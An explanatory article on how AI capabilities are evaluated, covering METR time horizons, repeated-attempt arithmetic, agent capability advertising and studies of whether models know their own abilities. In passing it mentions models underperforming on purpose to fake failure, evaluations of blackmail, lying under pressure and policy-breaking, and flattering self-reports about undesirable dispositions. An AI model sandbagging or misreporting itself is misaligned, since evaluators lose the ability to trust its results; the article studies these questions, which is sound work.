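# Measuring what AI models can do: running tasks instead of asking the model

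## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Capability evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Most of these models are large language models: programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response, including computer code and commands for other software. Their abilities come from training instead of being written in by developers, so someone has to find out afterwards what they are. The companies that build the models evaluate them, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and non-profit organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and that firms use them to judge whether it can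 take over particular tasks.

To find out whether a model can repair a faulty computer program, an evaluator could either ask the model or give it a faulty program to repair and test the result. Evaluations of the most advanced models, called frontier models, mainly use the second method. With either method, the evaluator first has to specify what "can" means, because the word is vague.

### The basic terms

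A *capability* is what a model can achieve at a stated success rate, given stated tools, prompts and budget, while a *propensity* is what it tends to do when left to choose. A model may decline to answer a question it could answer, and an evaluator who counts only correct answers will record that refusal as an inability. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of AISI, therefore distinguishes the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly from the percentage of attempted questions that it answers correctly. In one example, a model responds to questions about emotions by explaining that it is only a language model. That response is a habit from training and gives little information about what the model could have answered.

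A *self-report* is any statement by a model about its own abilities or behaviour: a yes or no, a probability, or a published list of skills. A *probe* is a task that an evaluator gives to a model and scores, in order to measure a capability. (AI researchers also use "probe" for a classifier that they train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. That is a different thing, and the word does not have that meaning here.)

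*Elicitation* is what evaluators do after training to bring out a model's best performance. They rewrite the prompt, add tools, allow repeated attempts, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Much of the work goes into the *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act in a loop. A language model on its own only returns text. If it writes a command, the scaffold runs it, passes back the output, and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

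Elicitation must not do the task for the model. As Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out, anyone can get a score of 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt, but that score doesn't indicate how well the model would do on questions it has not seen.

Underneath all of this is the idea that a capability is a regularity across many trials. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts it formally. Take a set of similar queries $q$ and a set of prompts $p$ in which to wrap them, score the model $\mathcal{M}$ on each combination with a metric $m$, and average. The capability is present if

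$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(\mathcal{M}; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed, and if small changes of wording do not destroy the result. The paper then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. The line is less sharp in practice than on paper, since fine-tuning is a form of training and evaluators count it as elicitation.

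One failure therefore proves very little. A model may miss an item because of an unlucky generation, an ambiguous question, or a fault in the software that reads its answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats an isolated failure as an observation and not yet a diagnosis. One success proves little too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability through the probability that a model solves a task within a computational budget, and sets a threshold $\delta$ to separate reliable solving from lucky guesses. Someone has to choose $\delta$, because nothing in the model determines it.

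### Four conditions of a capability claim

Even when X is clear, the question "Can the model do X?" is incomplete until the person asking specifies the required success rate, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

How often a model must succeed before we say it can do a task depends on why we are asking. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind its best-known measurement remarks that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical or people cannot easily check the output. Someone worried about misuse may have reason to care about a rate of 10%. The answer also depends on what counts as a success. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that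 none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two were at the top of Epoch's own index of model capabilities at the time.

A model's score can change with its tools and the scaffold that supplies them, even when the tasks stay the same. In a January 2026 comparison, METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks with two different evaluation programs. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with one program than with the other. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

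A model's budget is the time, money and text it may use. Evaluators usually count text in tokens, the short pieces of words that language models read and write. Carro and colleagues list the budget, along with tools and settings, under the "operational context" of an evaluation. Some developers now report part of the budget next to the score. OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

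The effect of repeated attempts follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that a model solves a given task in one attempt. It fails with probability $1 - p$. If the attempts are independent, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1 - p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.1$ chance of succeeding on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k = 10$ independent tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

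One success in several attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise it. An intruder who tries ten ways into a computer system will notice when one works, but a patient given ten different diagnoses by the same model can't tell which, if any, is right. The patient would do better to ask how often the model is right on every attempt. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, it gets all $k$ attempts right with probability $p^k$, which can be much lower than its chance of at least one success. A model with $p = 0.9$ on every question gets all five of five attempts right on only 59% of questions. Both kinds of score are published. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (November 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five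 independent attempts. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically generate five answers per question and average the grades, though they add that the best of the five might be more informative for some risks.

The $p$ in the formula has to be the success rate on a single task, but it is easy to put in an average across tasks by mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of them every time and about a third never, and its results varied on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on that last group. Its average would then be 50%, and putting 0.5 into the formula with ten attempts would predict success on 99.9% of the tasks. If the tasks it never solved really are beyond it, the true figure is about two thirds.

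METR normally runs each task six times. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try will fail all six runs 53% of the time, so GPT-5 might solve some of the tasks it failed in every run if it had more tries.

### The time horizon: one model, two answers

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known attempt to express a capability as a single number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take; for the others, it estimates the time. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.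 The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how many hours they take a person. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Nothing obliges anyone to read the curve at 50%. In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any required success rate $r$ as

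$$h\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $r = 0.5$ the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is just $h$. At $r = 0.8$ the bracket is one quarter. If $\beta$ is small, meaning that the model's success falls off slowly with length, the 80% horizon ends up far below the 50% one.

Whether Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, can do a software task that takes a person two hours depends on the success rate required. In late 2025, METR measured the model on its original suite of 170 tasks and put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The model can therefore do the two-hour task for someone who needs an even chance of success, but not for someone who needs it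 to succeed four times in five. The two published figures imply a success rate of about 63% on two-hour tasks and a 90% horizon of only about seven minutes (both are calculated from the formula and are not METR results).

These numbers are rough. METR's original 50% figure was 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR re-measured the model in January 2026, it got 320 minutes on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks and 270 minutes on the original tasks with different evaluation software. In March it also corrected a mistake in how it had been fitting the curves. The 80% figure has an additional weakness, because the curve has only two parameters and its upper end can't be fitted separately from its middle. Still, the changes on re-measurement are small compared with the tenfold drop from the 50% figure to the 80% figure, which comes purely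 from requiring more reliability.

Changing the kind of task changes the answer even more. The January note by one of METR's authors puts horizons for visual computer use, which requires working from what is on a screen, 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. The answer also depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests that model without letting it write out its reasoning before answering, and estimates that its 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though on a different suite of tasks from METR's.

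Newer models have gone well past Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),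 citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but this report is third-hand and deserves some caution.

### From a yes-or-no question to a trial with people

Evaluators can look for a capability in several ways, which differ greatly in cost. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive, using the repair of a faulty program as the example.

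| Method | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Asks "Can you repair faults like this one?" | Nothing |
| Stated probability | Asks "How likely are you to repair this fault?" | Nothing, unless someone also runs the task |
| Question-and-answer test | Shows the model twenty lines of code and asks where the fault is | The answer, against a key or marking guidance |
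| Agentic task | Gives the model the whole program, with tools to edit and run it | The repaired program, by running tests on it |
| Trial with human users | Has programmers repair faults, some with the model's help and some without | The difference between the two groups |

In an agentic task, the model acts over many steps through a scaffold, as in METR's suite. A trial with human users measures what people achieve with the model's help, which is slightly different from what the other tests measure. Carro and colleagues therefore class such trials as impact evaluations rather than capability evaluations.

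Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call question-and-answer tests AISI's broadest and fastest tool, because another language model can do most of the grading. They say that a full assessment would always combine these tests with longer tasks, randomised trials or both. They prefer open-ended questions to multiple choice, where a model can reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones.

A question-and-answer test is a probe, even though it is worded as a question to the model, because the evaluator can check the answer. A model that cannot find the fault in a piece of code will usually get "Where is the fault in this code?" wrong. The answer to "Can you find faults in code?" is a self-report, and a model can say yes whether or not it can find them. A stated probability is also a self-report, however precise it looks. An evaluator can check it only by running the task, and the task result, not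 the stated probability, then measures the capability.

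## Why is a model's own yes or no weak evidence?

The argument against relying on a model's word has three premises. The answer comes largely from text about other systems and from trained habits of speech, it leaves out the success rate and the conditions, and the model can give it without doing the task. None of these premises makes the answer worthless, and each is open to a reasonable objection. The first also leads to a testable prediction, which two researchers checked on a large scale in 2026.

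### The answer comes from training

A language model learns by predicting text, and its developers then train it further to shape how it talks to users. Some of the text is about AI systems, but most of that describes earlier systems, which could usually do less, because nobody could measure the new model's abilities before it existed. Developers can describe the new model in its prompt, but they would have to measure its abilities before they could state them there.

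METR gives the example of a model that replies, "As a language model, I can't use the internet to do research", although its scaffold lets it browse the web. An evaluator who only asked the model would wrongly record that it can't do online research. The reply was true of many earlier chatbots, and it is the kind of set phrase that a model picks up in training and repeats regardless of its tools. METR counts such replies among the failures that are easy to fix and unrelated to underlying ability. Describing the tools in the prompt may be enough to fix them.

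Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that training does not correct such errors because neither learning from text nor later training on people's preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

A model's yes or no may still be right, and even informed. The network that would do the task also produces the answer, so the answer might draw on the network's own state as well as its training text, much as people know whether they speak Portuguese without looking it up. AI models also resemble one another, so a model that has learned only what AI models in general find hard will often be right about itself. The claim that the answer comes only from training text therefore needs evidence. If it is true, a model's statements about itself should fit other models about as well as they fit the model that made them.

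### A yes or no leaves out the conditions

If an evaluator asks Claude Opus 4.5 whether it can do a two-hour software task, it could truthfully say yes or no, depending on the success rate required. The evaluator couldn't tell from the answer which conditions the model had assumed, and the model may not have assumed any definite ones.

An evaluator can get a more useful answer by specifying the tools and the budget, showing the model the task, and asking for a percentage. Models' forecasts of success on particular tasks are often better than chance. But a model asked for a number may not estimate a frequency. Blandfort and Pawar asked six small and mid-sized models how many times out of 100 they would act in a certain way, and 72% of the answers were exactly zero. When they asked the same models about a typical capable AI assistant in the same situations, 49% were exactly zero. They suggest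 that models answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not") but answer the question about AI assistants with an estimate. Most of the behaviours were undesirable, such as giving in to a user who is wrong, so models may be less likely to state a policy when asked about an ability.

The percentages models give for their confidence are also coarser than they look. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how well models monitor their own processing, describes an experiment by Dai in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. More than three quarters of the ratings fell on three values.

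### The claim costs nothing to make

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them because the price is too low, so the average car on sale gets worse. Buyers lower their offers in response, and eventually mostly lemons are left.

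*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this economic model to AI agents (models in scaffolds) that hand work to one another. Two published standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let an agent's provider publish a list of what the agent can do, and public directories of such agents are appearing. For each skill, a list gives the name, a description, and the form of the inputs and outputs, so a caller knows how to use it. The lists have no field for how often the skill works, on what kind of input it fails, what evidence supports the claim, or when someone should check it again, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical entries.

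The formal version has two types of provider, whose agents succeed with probability $r_H$ (high) or $r_L$ (low). If a share $\lambda$ of providers is of the high type and callers cannot tell them apart, callers should expect any agent to succeed with probability

$$\lambda r_H + (1 - \lambda) r_L$$

No wording of the list can separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. If some phrase led callers to expect better results, providers with unreliable agents could add it for free, and the phrase would stop being informative. So a provider who spends money making an agent reliable gets no more work or pay than one who does not. If reliability costs anything, nobody invests in it, and every agent on the market succeeds with probability $r_L$.

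The damage grows when agents delegate in chains. In Mittal's example, a contract review passes through three agents, each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time, and nothing along the way signals a problem.

Economists have three remedies for hidden quality, and Mittal proposes adding all of them to the agent standards. Providers can back their claims with reproducible evidence, such as a score on a named test with the date and sample size (signalling). Callers can give an agent a task whose answer they already know, or rely on an independent party that has tested it (screening). The network can also keep a record of past results that expires when the provider changes the model behind the agent (reputation). Honest claims become the better strategy when keeping up a false claim costs the provider more than it gains.

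Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of a live system. In its simulation, unreliable agents succeed 55% of the time and reliable ones 92%. Without checks, the average success rate fell to 55% within a few rounds. When checks made the loss from a false claim one and a half times the gain, it stayed near 92%. Mittal chose all these numbers and queried no language model, so the simulation illustrates the theory without testing it. It is unknown whether real directories are filling up with unreliable agents.

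The model also fits some self-reports better than others. Akerlof's sellers know what they have and profit by hiding it, and a company that lists an agent may be in that position. A model answering an evaluator's question sells nothing. Free statements can be quite informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a colleague estimates how long a job will take. Mittal allows for this in part, since in his account the typical false claim is a sincere report of a mistaken belief. In that case there is no deceit to deter, and what remains of the premise is the more modest point that a yes, unlike a repaired program, takes no ability to produce. (Failure is easier to fake, because a model might underperform on purpose.)

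### How much should each kind of evidence change a belief?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Call the evidence $E$, and suppose that the model is either able or unable to do a kind of task. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{able} \mid E)}{P(\text{unable} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{able})}{P(E \mid \text{unable})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the evidence appears when the model can do the task with how often it appears when the model can't. If the two rates are nearly equal, the evidence hardly matters.

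In this invented example, an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain kind of task. The model says yes for 90% of the tasks it can do, but also for 80% of those it can't. A model with the ability passes a given test task 60% of the time, and a model without it passes 2% of the time, through a fluke or a scoring error.

| Evidence | Probability if able | Probability if unable | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
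|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers yes | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| The model answers no | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The model passes the task once | 60% | 2% | 30 | 97% |
| The model fails the task once | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 29% |

The model's yes raises the evaluator's estimate that it can do the task by three percentage points, while a single success raises it by 47. With these numbers, a no is stronger evidence than a yes because this model rarely answers no. A failure is much weaker evidence than a success because a model that can do the task still fails four times in ten.

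It would take 29 independent yeses to provide as much evidence as one success at the task, and asking the same model again does not produce independent answers. Blandfort and Pawar split models' repeated predictions about themselves into two halves and found that the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. The models gave much the same answers each time, whether or not they were right.

A model's yes is weak evidence when the model says yes almost as often about tasks it cannot do as about tasks it can. If it said yes about only 10% of the tasks it could not do, a yes would raise the evaluator's belief to 90%. A test can also give weak evidence. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model without the ability would pass a quarter of the time by guessing, so one success would raise the belief only to 71%. Evaluators have to run the tasks to find out how often a model says yes about ones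 it cannot do.

### A test on twelve models

*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether a model's description of itself actually describes that model. Blandfort and Pawar used twelve model entries from six AI developers. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six came from running three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

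Nine evaluations tested the models. Eight concern behaviour, such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, or breaking company policy while working as an airline's customer-service agent. The ninth, called Capability, measures knowledge. It records how many of 20 multiple-choice questions per subject each model gets right on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

Each evaluation divides into conditions, which for Capability are the subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rate in each condition and compared the predictions with the measured rates. Their score was the Pearson correlation. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted rate in condition $i$, $y_i$ the measured one, and a bar marks an average over conditions, it is

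$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the results, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. It ignores the overall level, so a model whose predictions were 20 points too high in every subject would still score 1. The researchers chose to give a score of 0 to any model that gave the same answer everywhere.

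In their most important control, they asked the model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you" and gave it the same information. If a model has knowledge of itself, it should predict its own results better when asked about itself. They also tried predictions made without asking the model, such as the average measured result of the other models.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
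|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items, question about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' predictions about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Sampling the model on generated stand-in tasks | +0.14 | +0.01 |
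| Other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were close to useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. The researchers then compared the predictions each model made from the items with every other model's results. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with that model's own results and at +0.25 with other models' results, as we would expect from the premise about training text.

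Capability is the column that matters most here, and it comes with a large caveat from Blandfort and Pawar themselves. They estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model, using

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models', and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For Capability the share was about 4%, because the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard. There was very little private knowledge to find, so the similarity of +0.43 and +0.40 is weak evidence that models lack it. On the airline evaluations, where much more of the variation was specific to each model, the lack of self-knowledge is more telling.

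When the models were given only a description, their predictions correlated with their own results at just +0.06. They could have done well just by knowing which subjects AI models tend to do badly in, since the other models' results predicted a model's own at +0.83. They did better (+0.29) when the researchers gave them two subjects and asked in which one they were more likely to answer correctly, which suggests that part of the trouble is expressing a prediction as a number. In another check, the researchers asked each of the six smaller models to predict the results of a named model, sometimes itself. Predictions about themselves correlated with the results at +0.16 and predictions about the others at +0.15. All five of the other models predicted the results of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, better than it predicted its own.

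The predictions were also too high or too low on average, though this error was less dramatic. Models underestimated their accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points when given only a description, and overestimated it by 7 points when shown the items. On the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Self-reports about dispositions therefore have a flattering bias that is only slight in reports about knowledge.

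The stand-in tasks show that running a task is not always better than asking the model. For each condition, another language model read the description and wrote 25 matching scenarios. The model under test ran each scenario twice, and a third model graded the outcomes. This was the most expensive method in the study, yet it predicted the real results less well (+0.14) than asking with the exact items did. Showing the scenario writer ten real items did not help (+0.11). On an evaluation of blackmail and similar misconduct, scenarios written from the description did much better (+0.56), but adding real items made the predictions worse. The invented scenarios copied the format of the originals but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. A task result is good evidence about that task and others like it, but a task that shares only the format may measure something else.

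Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their advantage from a description was +0.02, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to exclude a modest improvement. The researchers ran the models between June and August 2026, so newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra are missing. The individual correlations are also noisy, because each is based on 7 to 33 conditions. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before scoring the final data, and three of them did not occur. Those that did include the finding that a question about AI agents in general does as well as a question about the model itself.

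### Do models know anything about themselves that outsiders do not?

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. A language model has privileged access if it has information about itself that another model could not get from the same prompts and outputs. If it has no such information, an evaluator could just as well ask the other model.

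The best-known evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself is a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did.

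Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with four models and got a more limited result. Binder and colleagues had trained models to predict small features of a single response, such as its second word. Models could learn to do this, but it did not help them predict how often they would behave in a certain way across many situations. Training on such rates worked for the kind of question the model had practised but did not transfer broadly to others. This training also changed the model's behaviour, so its predictions partly reflected how it had behaved before.

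One conjecture is that training might connect a model's reports to the computation behind its next response, which happens in a single pass, but that a rate across many situations is not present in any one pass. Evaluators use "capability" to mean a rate across many trials. If this conjecture is right, a model could have real access to its present state and still be unable to tell from that state what it can do.

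Experiments from 2025 had mixed results. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. They also looked at whether a model can report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model given the same prompt and text could infer the temperature equally well.

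*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in 2025, used a more direct method. While a model was running, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then checked whether the model reported it. Some models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey describes this as a limited, functional form of introspective awareness and says it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions.

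Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) have since criticized part of that evidence in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which re-examines two experimental designs. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states, and simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, and they could not reliably distinguish it from an odd input. Models that succeed at this task may be detecting that something is unusual without identifying the change as internal. Singh and colleagues conclude that the current evidence does not establish that language models monitor their own processing.

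Other work from 2026 is more positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the way they choose their outputs, though success on one task did not readily carry over to another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own decision helps another model predict what the first will do in other cases. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who found that a model fine-tuned to take risks can describe itself as risk-seeking when asked.

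These results are mostly about dispositions, meaning what a model will choose or which policy it follows. Blandfort and Pawar, discussing their Capability evaluation, point out a further difficulty with abilities. To predict whether it will answer correctly, a model has to know both what it will answer and what the correct answer is. Perfect self-knowledge would give it only the first. A model that believes a false date will accurately predict its answer but wrongly expect that answer to be correct.

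A partial internal signal could still be useful. A model's internal state might differ between facts it has learned well and facts it has not, much as a person often senses that they don't know a name before trying to recall it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether this gives a model an advantage in predicting its own results. It fine-tuned both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of the two would answer MMLU questions correctly. When they saw only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and also at predicting Llama's. When they also saw the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did.

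In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did find a private signal, but only on some questions. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal representation of the question or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own representation gave no advantage. The researchers suspected this was because models are usually right and wrong about the same things, which is also why so little of the Capability variation was specific to one model. When they looked only at questions on which the models' predictions conflicted, a model's own representation was consistently more informative about factual questions but gave no advantage in mathematical reasoning.

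This is the best evidence here that a model contains private information about its own ability. But the researchers read the signal from the model's internal activity with a classifier they had trained, rather than asking the model, so the result leaves open whether the information would reach its answer. The signal also appeared for recalling facts but not for working through a problem, which is closer to what a model must do to repair a program.

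## How well do models predict their own success?

A model's forecast of its own success can be useful if it is accurate, even if it draws on no private self-knowledge. Several research groups have tested such forecasts by asking models how likely they are to succeed at particular tasks, then running the tasks and comparing the results with the forecasts. On coding work, the models were far too optimistic, although most could rank tasks by difficulty a little better than chance. Their forecasts were better on short factual questions.

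### How to score a forecast

Suppose three models attempt the same five tasks, and each solves A and C and fails the rest. Before starting, each model states its probability of success. The figures in this table are invented.

| Task | Result | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 95% | 51% | 40% |
| B | Failure | 90% | 46% | 40% |
| C | Success | 85% | 41% | 40% |
| D | Failure | 80% | 36% | 40% |
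| E | Failure | 70% | 26% | 40% |
| **Average** | 40% solved | 84% | 40% | 40% |
| **Overconfidence** | | +44 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

*Overconfidence* is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. Model 1 predicted 84% on average and solved 40% of the tasks, so its overconfidence is 44 percentage points.

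A model is *calibrated* if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%, about 30% of those to which it gives 30%, and so on. To measure this, researchers sort the forecasts into groups of similar size and compare the average forecast in each group with the share of tasks solved. The expected calibration error is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, $\bar{p}_b$ is its average forecast and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share solved. With tasks A and B in one group and the other three in a second, Model 1's gaps are 42.5 and 45 points, and their weighted average is 44. (Real studies usually have ten groups.) Errors in opposite directions cancel out in overconfidence but not in calibration error, so a model that is much too high on half its tasks and much too low on the rest can have an overconfidence of zero.

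*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. Model 1 ranks five correctly and puts B above C in the sixth, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Model 2's forecasts are Model 1's minus 44 points, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Model 3 gives every task the same forecast. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

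Model 1 ranks tasks well, but its forecasts are far too high: even the lowest is a 70% chance of success. They would help someone decide which task to try first, but would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work. Subtracting 44 points would fix the forecasts, but nobody could know the size of that correction without running the tasks. Model 3 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in choosing between tasks.

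The *Brier score* combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, and Model 1 does worse.

### Early evidence from short questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Their forecasts were the probabilities they assigned to each letter as the next piece of text, rather than percentages they wrote down. The largest models were well calibrated on these questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above"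 made both accuracy and calibration worse.

The researchers tried two methods on open-ended questions. In the first, the model answered and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. These estimates were well calibrated when the prompt included examples and less so when it did not, and they improved when the model was shown several of its own answers to the same question. In the second, the researchers trained an additional output to predict whether the model would get the question right before it answered. After training only on trivia questions, this output could separate arithmetic, coding and story-completion items that the model could do from those it could not, though its probabilities on these unfamiliar tasks were poorly calibrated. The predicted probability also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document that answered the question.

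This is the best case for asking a model, and later work supports it for facts. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate themselves on 38 kinds of task. Failures were easier to predict on recall or recognition tasks than on those that needed several steps of reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and interpreting drawings, in which models' confidence was about as accurate as people's or more so.

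### Forecasts before coding tasks

Most of the tasks that evaluators care about take more than a sentence to complete, and models are worse at predicting their success on these. Barkan and colleagues studied *in-advance confidence*, a model's estimate of its chance of success before it tries a task. The accuracy of this estimate affects risk as well as convenience. Someone who uses an AI agent for a cyberattack may be caught if an attempt fails, so an agent that can tell which attempts will fail is more dangerous.

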